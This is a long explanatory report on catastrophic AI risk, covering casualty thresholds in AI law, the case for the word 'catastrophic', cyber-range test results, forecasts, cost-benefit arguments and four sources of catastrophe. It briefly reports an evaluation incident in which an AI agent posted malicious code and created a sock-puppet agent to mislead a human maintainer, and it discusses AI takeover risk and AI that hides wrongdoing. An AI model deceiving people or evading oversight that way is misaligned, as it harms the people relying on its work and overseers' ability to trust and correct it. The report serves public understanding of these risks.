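How many people an incident kills depends heavily on luck. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital, and it would have killed many more if the cult had made purer sarin and spread it better. A model that could help with such an attack is dangerous because of the harm it makes possible. Waiting for a forecast of thousands of deaths would mean relying on the attackers to make similar mistakes.

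Developers and regulators can also show more easily that a risk meets a low threshold. They have to judge the risk before any harm has happened, usually from tests of what a model can do. These tests may show that a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, but not whether the result would be 60 deaths or 6,000. If the threshold were in the thousands, a company could concede the danger and spend years disputing the estimate, but it would have less room to do so with a threshold of 50.

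Other safety laws have even lower thresholds. Cimino compared the power to block a model with the emergency powers in occupational safety. Mowshowitz answered that the federal workplace safety law lets the government ask a court to restrain an imminent danger and obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer. That law has no 50-person minimum, and a condition that could kill one worker is enough. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison understates the problem, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

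The main argument for a high casualty threshold is that governments could abuse the power to halt a model. Cimino wrote that this authority is substantial and needs safeguards, which is true at any threshold. A government that can block a widely used product on thin evidence can also threaten to do so for political reasons, and people who rely on the model lose something when it disappears. These concerns are a good reason to require evidence and a quick hearing, but a weaker reason to require a high casualty count, because an official acting in bad faith can allege 5,000 deaths as easily as 50.

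A low threshold could also cover ordinary accidents, but SB 53's other conditions already exclude many of these. A coach crash caused by a navigation error would not meet them, however many people were on board. Legislators can therefore combine a low threshold with a narrow list of causes, or a higher threshold with a broader list. The hypothetical Bhopal accident suggests that California's list is too narrow. Adding grossly negligent conduct to it would probably do more good than lowering the threshold from 50 to 25.

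A low threshold makes the term less clear. A legislator and a philosopher may both use "catastrophic" for events that differ in size by a factor of millions, and some researchers already find the word too weak for human extinction. Writers can avoid most of this confusion by giving a figure for the harm alongside the word.

In November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for definitions of both the harms from AI and the risks that are acceptable. The American laws attempt to define only the harms. They set the number of casualties that makes a harm catastrophic, but not how probable the harm must be, beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A certain loss of 50 lives and a one-in-20-million chance of losing a billion have the same expected death toll, but few people would regard them as equally acceptable. A casualty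 threshold cannot determine which of them a government should tolerate.

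## The case for saying "catastrophic" instead of "long-term"

People who want to stop calling AI's worst dangers "long-term" usually argue that the dangers may come within a few years, that AI could cause them without matching people at everything, and that most of the people at risk are already alive. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, but they depend on each other more than they seem to. In particular, the third claim is much weaker if the danger is 50 years away.

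### How soon

"Long-term" is the wrong word for a disaster that could happen next year. In 2026 there was good evidence that AI could already do some dangerous things, while forecasters disagreed by decades about when it would be able to do nearly everything.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can hack by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, although the designers had not planted a way in. The institute took five months to design, build and secure the range, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra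 got through it in a median of 15.4 hours, for $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Progress had been fast all year. In April the AI Security Institute reported that a model had finished its easier range, a small and weakly defended company network, for the first time, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year.

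Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. Even a successful break-in at one company usually ends in stolen data or a ransom demand, not a catastrophe. The test is strong evidence that AI can now do the work of skilled attackers, but weaker evidence that anybody will soon use it to do enormous damage.

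Real attacks have been slower to change. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

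Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined OpenAI's board, has warned of a danger much larger than hacking. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

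Christiano has also given odds for the coming year. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three if nobody slows its development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The figures are compatible because an AI could have that power and not use it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of the incidents behind Christiano's alarm. During a safety evaluation, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then created a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

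Most forecasters expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The survey asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

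The experts' 2050 estimate leaves a substantial chance of earlier arrival. They also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, again assuming that it happens this century. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a one in five chance of arrival within 13 years.

The panel's dates may also be late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new result put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is the kind of error one would expect from people who are underestimating the pace of progress, though it doesn't refute the date of 2050, because software is only one of the many occupations in the definition.

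Someone who still expects powerful AI around 2060 can fairly object that "long-term" describes it well enough. Another objection is tactical, since anyone who promotes a risk by calling it imminent will lose credibility if the predicted date passes uneventfully, as the pioneers who expected human-level machines soon after 1965 did. But I don't count this second objection against "catastrophic", because the word doesn't commit a speaker to any date.

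### A few abilities may be enough

The forecasting panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats professionals in every non-physical occupation, but an AI could do great damage long before then. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs help with microbiology, and the model that helps them doesn't also have to be good at teaching history or negotiating a lease. The panel's forecast is therefore little help in predicting when AI will have a particular dangerous capability.

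Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but was hampered by a lack of technology and expertise. An AI model that supplied the expertise would remove one of those obstacles. Christiano extends the argument to AI takeover. As Patel summarises it, even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

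The best reply is that a disaster usually takes many steps, and an attacker who is stuck on one of them fails. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". The attacks that the NCSC reported in November weren't especially clever. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the AI tools didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't have done without them.

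AI gave those attackers speed, scale and persistence at a lower price, which is enough for some harms. Suppose real hospitals were as easy to break into as Zero Energy, and an attacker had a model without safeguards. Breaking into a thousand hospitals at $168 each would cost $168,000, and the combined harm could be catastrophic even if no single break-in involved anything new.

Being able to repeat attempts easily helps much less with a pathogen, because somebody still has to grow it in a laboratory. A takeover is even harder, because the AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, or get people to do it, which seems to require a broad range of abilities. So the second premise is most convincing for cyberattacks and least convincing for takeover, the case that people most often call "long-term".

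### The people at stake are alive now

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that people worried about AI should talk about existential risk instead of longtermism, because the disaster they fear might kill you and everyone you know. People don't need a theory about future generations to object to that.

In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked what is controversial about longtermists' belief that AI research had a significant chance of leading to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. Many people think the belief is false, but hardly anyone thinks it would be unimportant if true. Yglesias compared the situation to discovering, during a bed-net programme, a malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The discoverer would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but wouldn't need to argue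 for the philosophy that led to the bed nets.

An earlier essay, *The 'far future' is not just the far future*, made this point using age statistics. At the time, the world's median age was 29.6 and life expectancy was 72.2, so a typical person could expect to live about 40 more years. If AI transforms the world within 50 years, for better or worse, most people alive today will see at least some of the change.

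Longtermists and people who care only about those alive today both want to prevent a nuclear war, but they compare its possible outcomes differently. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone than to kill 99% of humanity. The two are almost equally bad for someone who cares only about people alive today, but a longtermist thinks the difference is enormous, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years.

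Eli Lifland, who examined arguments like Yglesias's, objected that wanting to prevent a disaster is not the same as prioritizing it over other good causes. He concluded that existential risk ranks first only if future people count. Yglesias replied that such rankings are a little unreal, since a columnist who wrote about AI every day would bore readers and achieve nothing, and can also give money to fight malaria. That answer is sensible for a columnist but less so for a government, which has to decide how much to spend.

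### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley tried to answer that question with cost-benefit analysis, the method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The rest is arithmetic:

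1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
3. Agencies value a life by looking at how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its lowest was about $7 million. At $7 million each, 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
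4. Agencies also count future benefits for less than immediate ones. Shulman and Thornley use a high official discount rate, 7% a year, and treat the whole benefit as arriving at the end of the decade. That reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even without counting foreigners and future generations.

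| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point reduction, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1-point reduction, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| 0.01-point reduction, $7 million per life, 7% | $65 billion | 0.16 |
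| 0.1-point reduction that comes in 50 years, $7 million per life, 7% | $43 billion | 0.11 |

The first four rows come from Shulman and Thornley, who consider the 0.5-point reduction more realistic than the 0.1-point one. The last two rows apply their method with less favourable assumptions, and the package fails badly.

The reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. They think this is a low bar, but acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they had. How low it is depends on the size of the initial risk. They use estimates from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear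 war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade, so the measures would have to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If Ord's numbers are ten times too high, they would have to remove more than half.

AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the money, while almost $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics, so the calculation is mainly an argument about disease. But the same reasoning would easily justify the AI spending, since $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

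The argument from present people depends on the argument from timing, as the table's last row shows. If the reduction in risk comes 50 years from now, discounting shrinks the benefit to $43 billion, and many of the people it would save have not been born yet. Someone who expects no danger from AI before 2075 would have to care about future generations to justify spending this much today.

A donor who cares equally about everyone alive also has cheaper ways to save lives than the US government does. In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barnes (2023) doubted that preventing catastrophes beats helping people and animals directly if only present generations count. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a 0.1-point reduction in risk saves an average of 5 million lives worldwide, so the package costs roughly $2,000 per year of life if each person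 has 40 years left. Open Philanthropy expects most of its global health grants to buy a year of healthy life for about $50. AI safety research would match that only if its $10 billion achieved the full 0.1-point reduction by itself.

Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project replied to Barnes that, in the group's rough calculations, it was hard to find a better option than preventing catastrophes, even over ten years, if one accepted very uncertain estimates. So the interests of people alive today are enough to justify a government programme. They may also make AI safety a donor's first choice, depending on how much the donor thinks the research achieves.

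### Does the longtermist argument overshoot?

Shulman and Thornley have another reason for leaving future generations out. They think a well-known longtermist argument "overshoots", meaning that it supports more prevention but also supports sacrifices that almost nobody would accept. Its premise is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion good lives. A measure that lowered the risk by one in a million would then save a million lives on average. If each life is valued at $7 million, the measure would be worth $7 trillion, about what the US federal government spends in a year.

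Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took this seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It could also build colonies deep underground, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to restart civilisation. Voters would throw out the government for raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for all this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, while asking people to pay little more than protection is worth to them.

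Ord disagreed in an online reply, arguing that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without making it infinitely important. For example, one might feel that our generation has no right to break a chain that goes back 10,000 generations. He also argued that caring equally about people in every century doesn't entitle governments to demand unlimited sacrifices. Most of us believe that people matter equally wherever they were born, but we still think there are limits to what one person must give up for strangers abroad. Ord doubted, too, that longtermists had made any serious proposals that demand too much. His own book, *The Precipice*, suggests that the world spend at least 100 times more on existential risks than it does now, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of world output.

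The reply to Ord was that the chapter criticises only the argument from the huge number of possible future lives, and that other longtermist arguments may well avoid overshooting. But those arguments don't tell a finance ministry how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Ord shows that longtermists can consistently accept limits, but cost-benefit analysis gives a government a budget, unlike a feeling about an unbroken chain of generations.

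### Open Philanthropy's changes of name

Open Philanthropy has changed its vocabulary twice, for different reasons. It renamed one of its two main portfolios from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". Its stated reason was that the risks "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". The new name also paired better with that of its other portfolio, "Global Health and Wellbeing". Barnes noticed similar changes elsewhere in 2023, such as the Longtermism Fund becoming the Emerging Challenges Fund.

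Open Philanthropy later renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", this time moving away from the language of risk. It wanted to correct some people's impression that it opposed AI or technological progress in general, to cover work on AI's benefits, and to say what it was for. Most of the grants would still go to preventing catastrophes, and its staff still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible".

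The first change suggests that "long-term" was too narrow for what Open Philanthropy funded, and the second suggests that "risk" was also too narrow. An organisation that wants to prevent disasters and also help AI cure diseases can't describe all its work with the word "catastrophic".

### What the switch leaves out

Some long-run concerns involve no catastrophe. Barnes described a future in which humanity survives but achieves only 1% of what it could have. For a longtermist, getting from there to 100% is worth 99 times as much as getting from extinction to 1%. Yet nobody dies in the mediocre future, and no threshold of severity applies. Barnes also mentioned factory farming, which could continue indefinitely, and slow work such as reforming institutions or saving money to give away later. People who think only about catastrophes tend to overlook all of these.

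A commenter called Arepo replied that longtermists had already neglected most of these subjects. Arepo said they had concentrated on extinction, with little justification except that other changes to the long-run future are hard to think about, and that it would be an improvement if people now took smaller catastrophes seriously too. This is a good reply to longtermists who miss the old word, but it doesn't get the neglected subjects more attention. Open Philanthropy's interest in better futures, which it mentioned when it renamed its AI programme, may do more for them.

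Present people might also decline to pay for some kinds of protection. Shulman and Thornley's example is a refuge that would help civilisation recover after a disaster. It would do little for people alive today, most of whom would be outside it, but it could matter enormously to later generations. They suggest that longtermists should argue openly for such measures and that governments should fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay.

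Barnes also worried about honesty. Barnes guessed that the change was almost entirely about public relations, and thought it somewhat deceptive to persuade people with one reason while acting on another. Doing so could also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the case for AI safety worked only if future generations count, and somebody then showed that they don't. A person who knew the whole argument would move to another cause, while one who had heard only about catastrophes might carry on.

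Several of the people involved denied that publicity was the reason. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had drafted a similar proposal in the summer of 2022. Zabel said colleagues doing outreach were mostly trying to interest people in AI and other catastrophic risks, but kept using terms that described this poorly. Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner then strengthened the case. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, was personally disappointed to see longtermism fade. But Townsend said the group had chosen "reducing global catastrophic risks" because donors could support it for different reasons, some to protect future generations and others to protect people alive today. A commenter called Vanessa, for example, worked on technical AI safety but was not a longtermist.

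It isn't clear that saying "catastrophic" instead of "long-term" is good publicity. David Moss, who had worked on message testing at the research group Rethink Priorities, knew of no study that directly compared the two terms, and said that results in this area are often surprising.

Arepo thought that the earlier talk of existential risk had been more misleading than anything Barnes described. Advocates had told people that AI might kill them and everyone they knew, while caring seriously only about disasters that leave almost no survivors. The word "catastrophic" could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a woman gives money to a charity that promises to reduce catastrophic risks, because she wants her children to be safe. The charity can spend it on preventing a pandemic that might kill 200 million people, or on a bunker where a few thousand could survive something far worse. She would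 expect it to work on preventing the pandemic, so if it intends to build the bunker, it should tell her before she gives.

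## Four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organisations and rogue AI

A definition based on severity doesn't explain how a disaster would come about, which anyone trying to prevent one needs to know. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which released the one-sentence statement on extinction that year, and they wrote for the general public. They describe a catastrophe as having "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people" but don't set a number of deaths.

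### Sorting by cause

A medical AI could start promoting cancer instead of curing it if one sign in its scoring rule changed from plus to minus. A hacker could change the sign to kill people, or a programmer could change it by mistake while tidying the code. A cosmic ray could strike the memory chip, or an AI that can modify itself could rewrite the rule. The harm to patients is the same in every case, but a better password helps only against the hacker, and code review helps mainly against the mistake.

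The hacker and the cosmic ray are examples from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified dangerous AIs by whether they became dangerous before or after release and by which of four kinds of cause made them so, which gives eight pathways. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2016 workshop version as the basis of their own scheme, but they kept only the causes.

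| Source in Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of cause | Nearest heading in Yampolskiy | Example from Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | On purpose | A hacker corrupts a safe system |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Environment | A cosmic ray flips a bit |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | By mistake | A bug in the source code |
| Rogue AI | Internal | Independently | A self-improving system comes to pursue its own goals |

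The AI race is the loosest match. Yampolskiy's "environment" was a small category of oddities, including an AI extracted from an alien radio signal. Hendrycks and colleagues' corresponding category covers competition between companies and states, a far bigger subject. They also count badly chosen goals as a route to rogue AI, while Yampolskiy mostly treated them as design mistakes.

They also disagree about priorities. Yampolskiy thought an AI deliberately made malevolent was the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues think failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also started from Yampolskiy's causes.

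### Malicious use

Malicious use means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with engineered pandemics. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and reason that the danger grows in proportion to that number. If AI assistants raised it to 3 million, the danger would be a hundred times greater. This assumes that the newcomers would be as likely to do harm as trained virologists, which nobody knows. They might be more likely to, since they would have no colleagues or supervisors to notice that something was wrong.

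The 2023 paper gives a small-scale example from chemistry, in which researchers changed an AI that designs medicines to select for harmful molecules instead of harmless ones. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Making a molecule is much harder than designing it, but a disease, unlike a chemical, spreads by itself once released. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe within about 100 days of its discovery, too fast for any new defence.

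A careless person could start such a catastrophe as easily as a malicious one. When many groups can each publish a dangerous model, the least cautious group effectively decides for everyone. Suppose 100 research groups can each publish a powerful biology model, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

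People could also release AI agents, systems that act on their own, with orders to do damage. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent collected information about nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its failure to its inability to plan ahead, hack computers or keep itself running. The best models can now at least hack computers, as the AI Security Institute's results from December 2026 show.

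The last two hazards are propaganda and the permanent concentration of power. AI can write a different lie for each reader and deliver it through a chatbot the reader regards as a friend. People who can't tell what is true may trust only their own side, and so be unable to agree on how to deal with shared problems, including AI. AI surveillance could make a dictatorship very hard to remove. Past dictators needed huge numbers of officials, any of whom might refuse an order, and their regimes were weakest when the ruler died. An AI system could do the officials' work with few staff and keep running after the ruler's death.

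The obvious defence against terrorists, keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands while watching everyone else, would also suit a dictator. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a balance. They propose:

- strict access controls on AI for biological research, and removal of dangerous biological knowledge from general-purpose models, along with ordinary public-health measures such as testing wastewater for new diseases;
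- access to dangerous abilities only through cloud services, for customers whose identity the company has checked, and proof of minimal risk before anyone publishes a model;
- research on software that detects misuse even when the attacker is trying to hide it;
- legal liability for developers, perhaps including strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of the biological danger, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people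 with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, so the participants' lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Models have since improved, and those from 2026 no longer make some of these mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate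 as novices without it on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

Anthropic said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not say the same of its newest models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*). The company had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Such research can lead to better vaccines, so access controls can also hinder useful work. A former US defence official, quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), wants only trusted researchers to have AI tools this capable, much as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023.

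The use of AI for propaganda and surveillance doesn't depend on laboratory skills and is further along. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Ortutay reports nine influence campaigns, some with hundreds of fake accounts. These cases come from a single company, which chose the most notable ones, so they show that governments and propagandists are using AI but not how often.

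### The AI race

In an AI race, competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it, which can end in a disaster that none of them wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders deciding whether to make their weapons more autonomous. The leaders estimate that doing so brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could cause human extinction, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war.

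If automation would prevent defeat entirely, and losing control would mean extinction, a leader who minimises expected loss will automate whenever defeat seems more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). Many leaders would think defeat was that bad. But the 99% chance of defeat depends on what the enemy does. If each side could verify that the other wasn't automating, holding back would no longer mean defeat, and neither would have a reason to accept the 10% risk of losing control.

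Most of the military evidence available in 2023 is small in scale. A drone in Libya probably attacked retreating soldiers in March 2020 without a human operator. Weapons like this make war easier to start, because a government can attack without risking its own soldiers. AI could also help cyberattackers hide their identity, which could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

Automating military decisions could lead to catastrophe because machines act so quickly. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though the market soon recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which two automated militaries answer each other's attacks before anyone can work out that the first was a malfunction. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. An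 automatic system might have fired in response, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was a false alarm.

Companies race as well. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive said "A race starts today", and within weeks the chatbot was threatening users. That did little damage, but haste has done much more in older industries. Ford rushed out the Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Boeing, trying to keep up with Airbus, didn't adequately test a new control system for the 737 MAX or train pilots to use it, and 346 people died in two crashes.

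Competition also encourages companies to replace staff with AI. A company that keeps human workers may lose to a rival whose AI does the same work more cheaply, so each company automates a little more. Millions could lose their jobs, and people could gradually come to depend on systems they no longer understand. AI research could also be automated. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, and expect decades of progress in a few months. Progress would probably be slower, because experiments also need computing power, which copying the researchers doesn't provide.

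In their most unusual argument, Hendrycks and colleagues expect natural selection to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that gains influence at humans' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a system that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and may make more money. The argument draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. AI models differ, developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, and some spread much more widely than others.

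Selection doesn't have to produce selfishness. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the friendly ones, and AI companies choose which models to develop further. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that companies choose whatever competes best. Which view is right depends on how often customers and regulators notice bad behaviour. A chatbot that insults people will lose customers quickly, while an accounting program that hides illegal deductions might keep them for years.

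To slow the race, they propose safety regulation that applies to all developers, so that careful companies don't lose out, and verifiable international agreements. Humans would have to approve important decisions, above all any launch of nuclear weapons. Companies would document their training data, and defenders would use AI against cyberattacks. Eventually governments might take control of general-purpose AI and develop it jointly, as European countries collaborate on particle physics at CERN.

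Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, charged that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Ortutay). This is one insider's judgement, and it doesn't identify a safeguard that either company skipped. There is firmer evidence of how far some competitors will go to catch up. Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of hacking attempts to extract Claude's abilities. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, a company that pauses for more testing can't count on keeping its lead.

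### Organisational risks

Organisational risk is the chance of an accident caused by how the organisations that build or run AI are managed. To distinguish it from the risk of AI races, Hendrycks and colleagues chose disasters in which they thought competition played little part. The space race had mostly ended by 1986, when the shuttle Challenger exploded and killed everyone on board. Chernobyl was a state-run power plant with no foreign rival. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people.

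Challenger is a doubtful example. NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellite launches, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. Sverdlovsk is more convincing because the laboratory was secret and had no customers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because the parts interact in ways nobody planned. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown the operators a valve was closed. AI may be harder to manage than a reactor, because engineers understand reactors well, while even the people who build AI models can't fully explain how the models work. Flaws can also take years to find. Amateurs learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, by exploiting a weakness that had gone unnoticed.

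OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while cleaning up the code. Nobody stopped the training, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The only harm was wasted computing time and unpleasant output. The same mistake in an AI that ran a chemical plant could kill people. Leaking a model could be worse still, because a company can correct its own copy but can't recall the copies that other people have made.

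Weak safety culture turns mistakes like these into disasters. In one of the paper's stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers, and the other executives answer that competitors do even less. A hacker then uses the model to get further into a bank's network than anyone before. The attack fails, and the executives take this as proof that their safeguards work. The chief risk officer resigns, and terrorists use the model after that to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story is invented, but it is believable that executives would mistake a near miss, which is evidence of danger, for evidence of safety.

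Some of the real examples are less solid. To show that people sometimes defeat their own safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues repeat a former launch officer's claim that the US Air Force once set its nuclear missile codes to eight zeros. The article they cite for this reports the Air Force's denial in its headline.

The main design principle in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is to have several layers of defence, which the paper compares to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous failures, only 1 failure in 10,000 gets through all four. If a shared flaw makes every layer miss the same failures, 1 in 10 gets through. A company that uses one AI model to write its code, check it and monitor the result may therefore have fewer independent layers than it thinks.

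They also want companies to hire outside experts to attack their systems, release models in stages, appoint a chief risk officer and internal auditors, and protect their models from theft. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. At least 30% of research scientists would work on safety. In 2023 there were about 50 papers on making AI more capable for every paper on safety.

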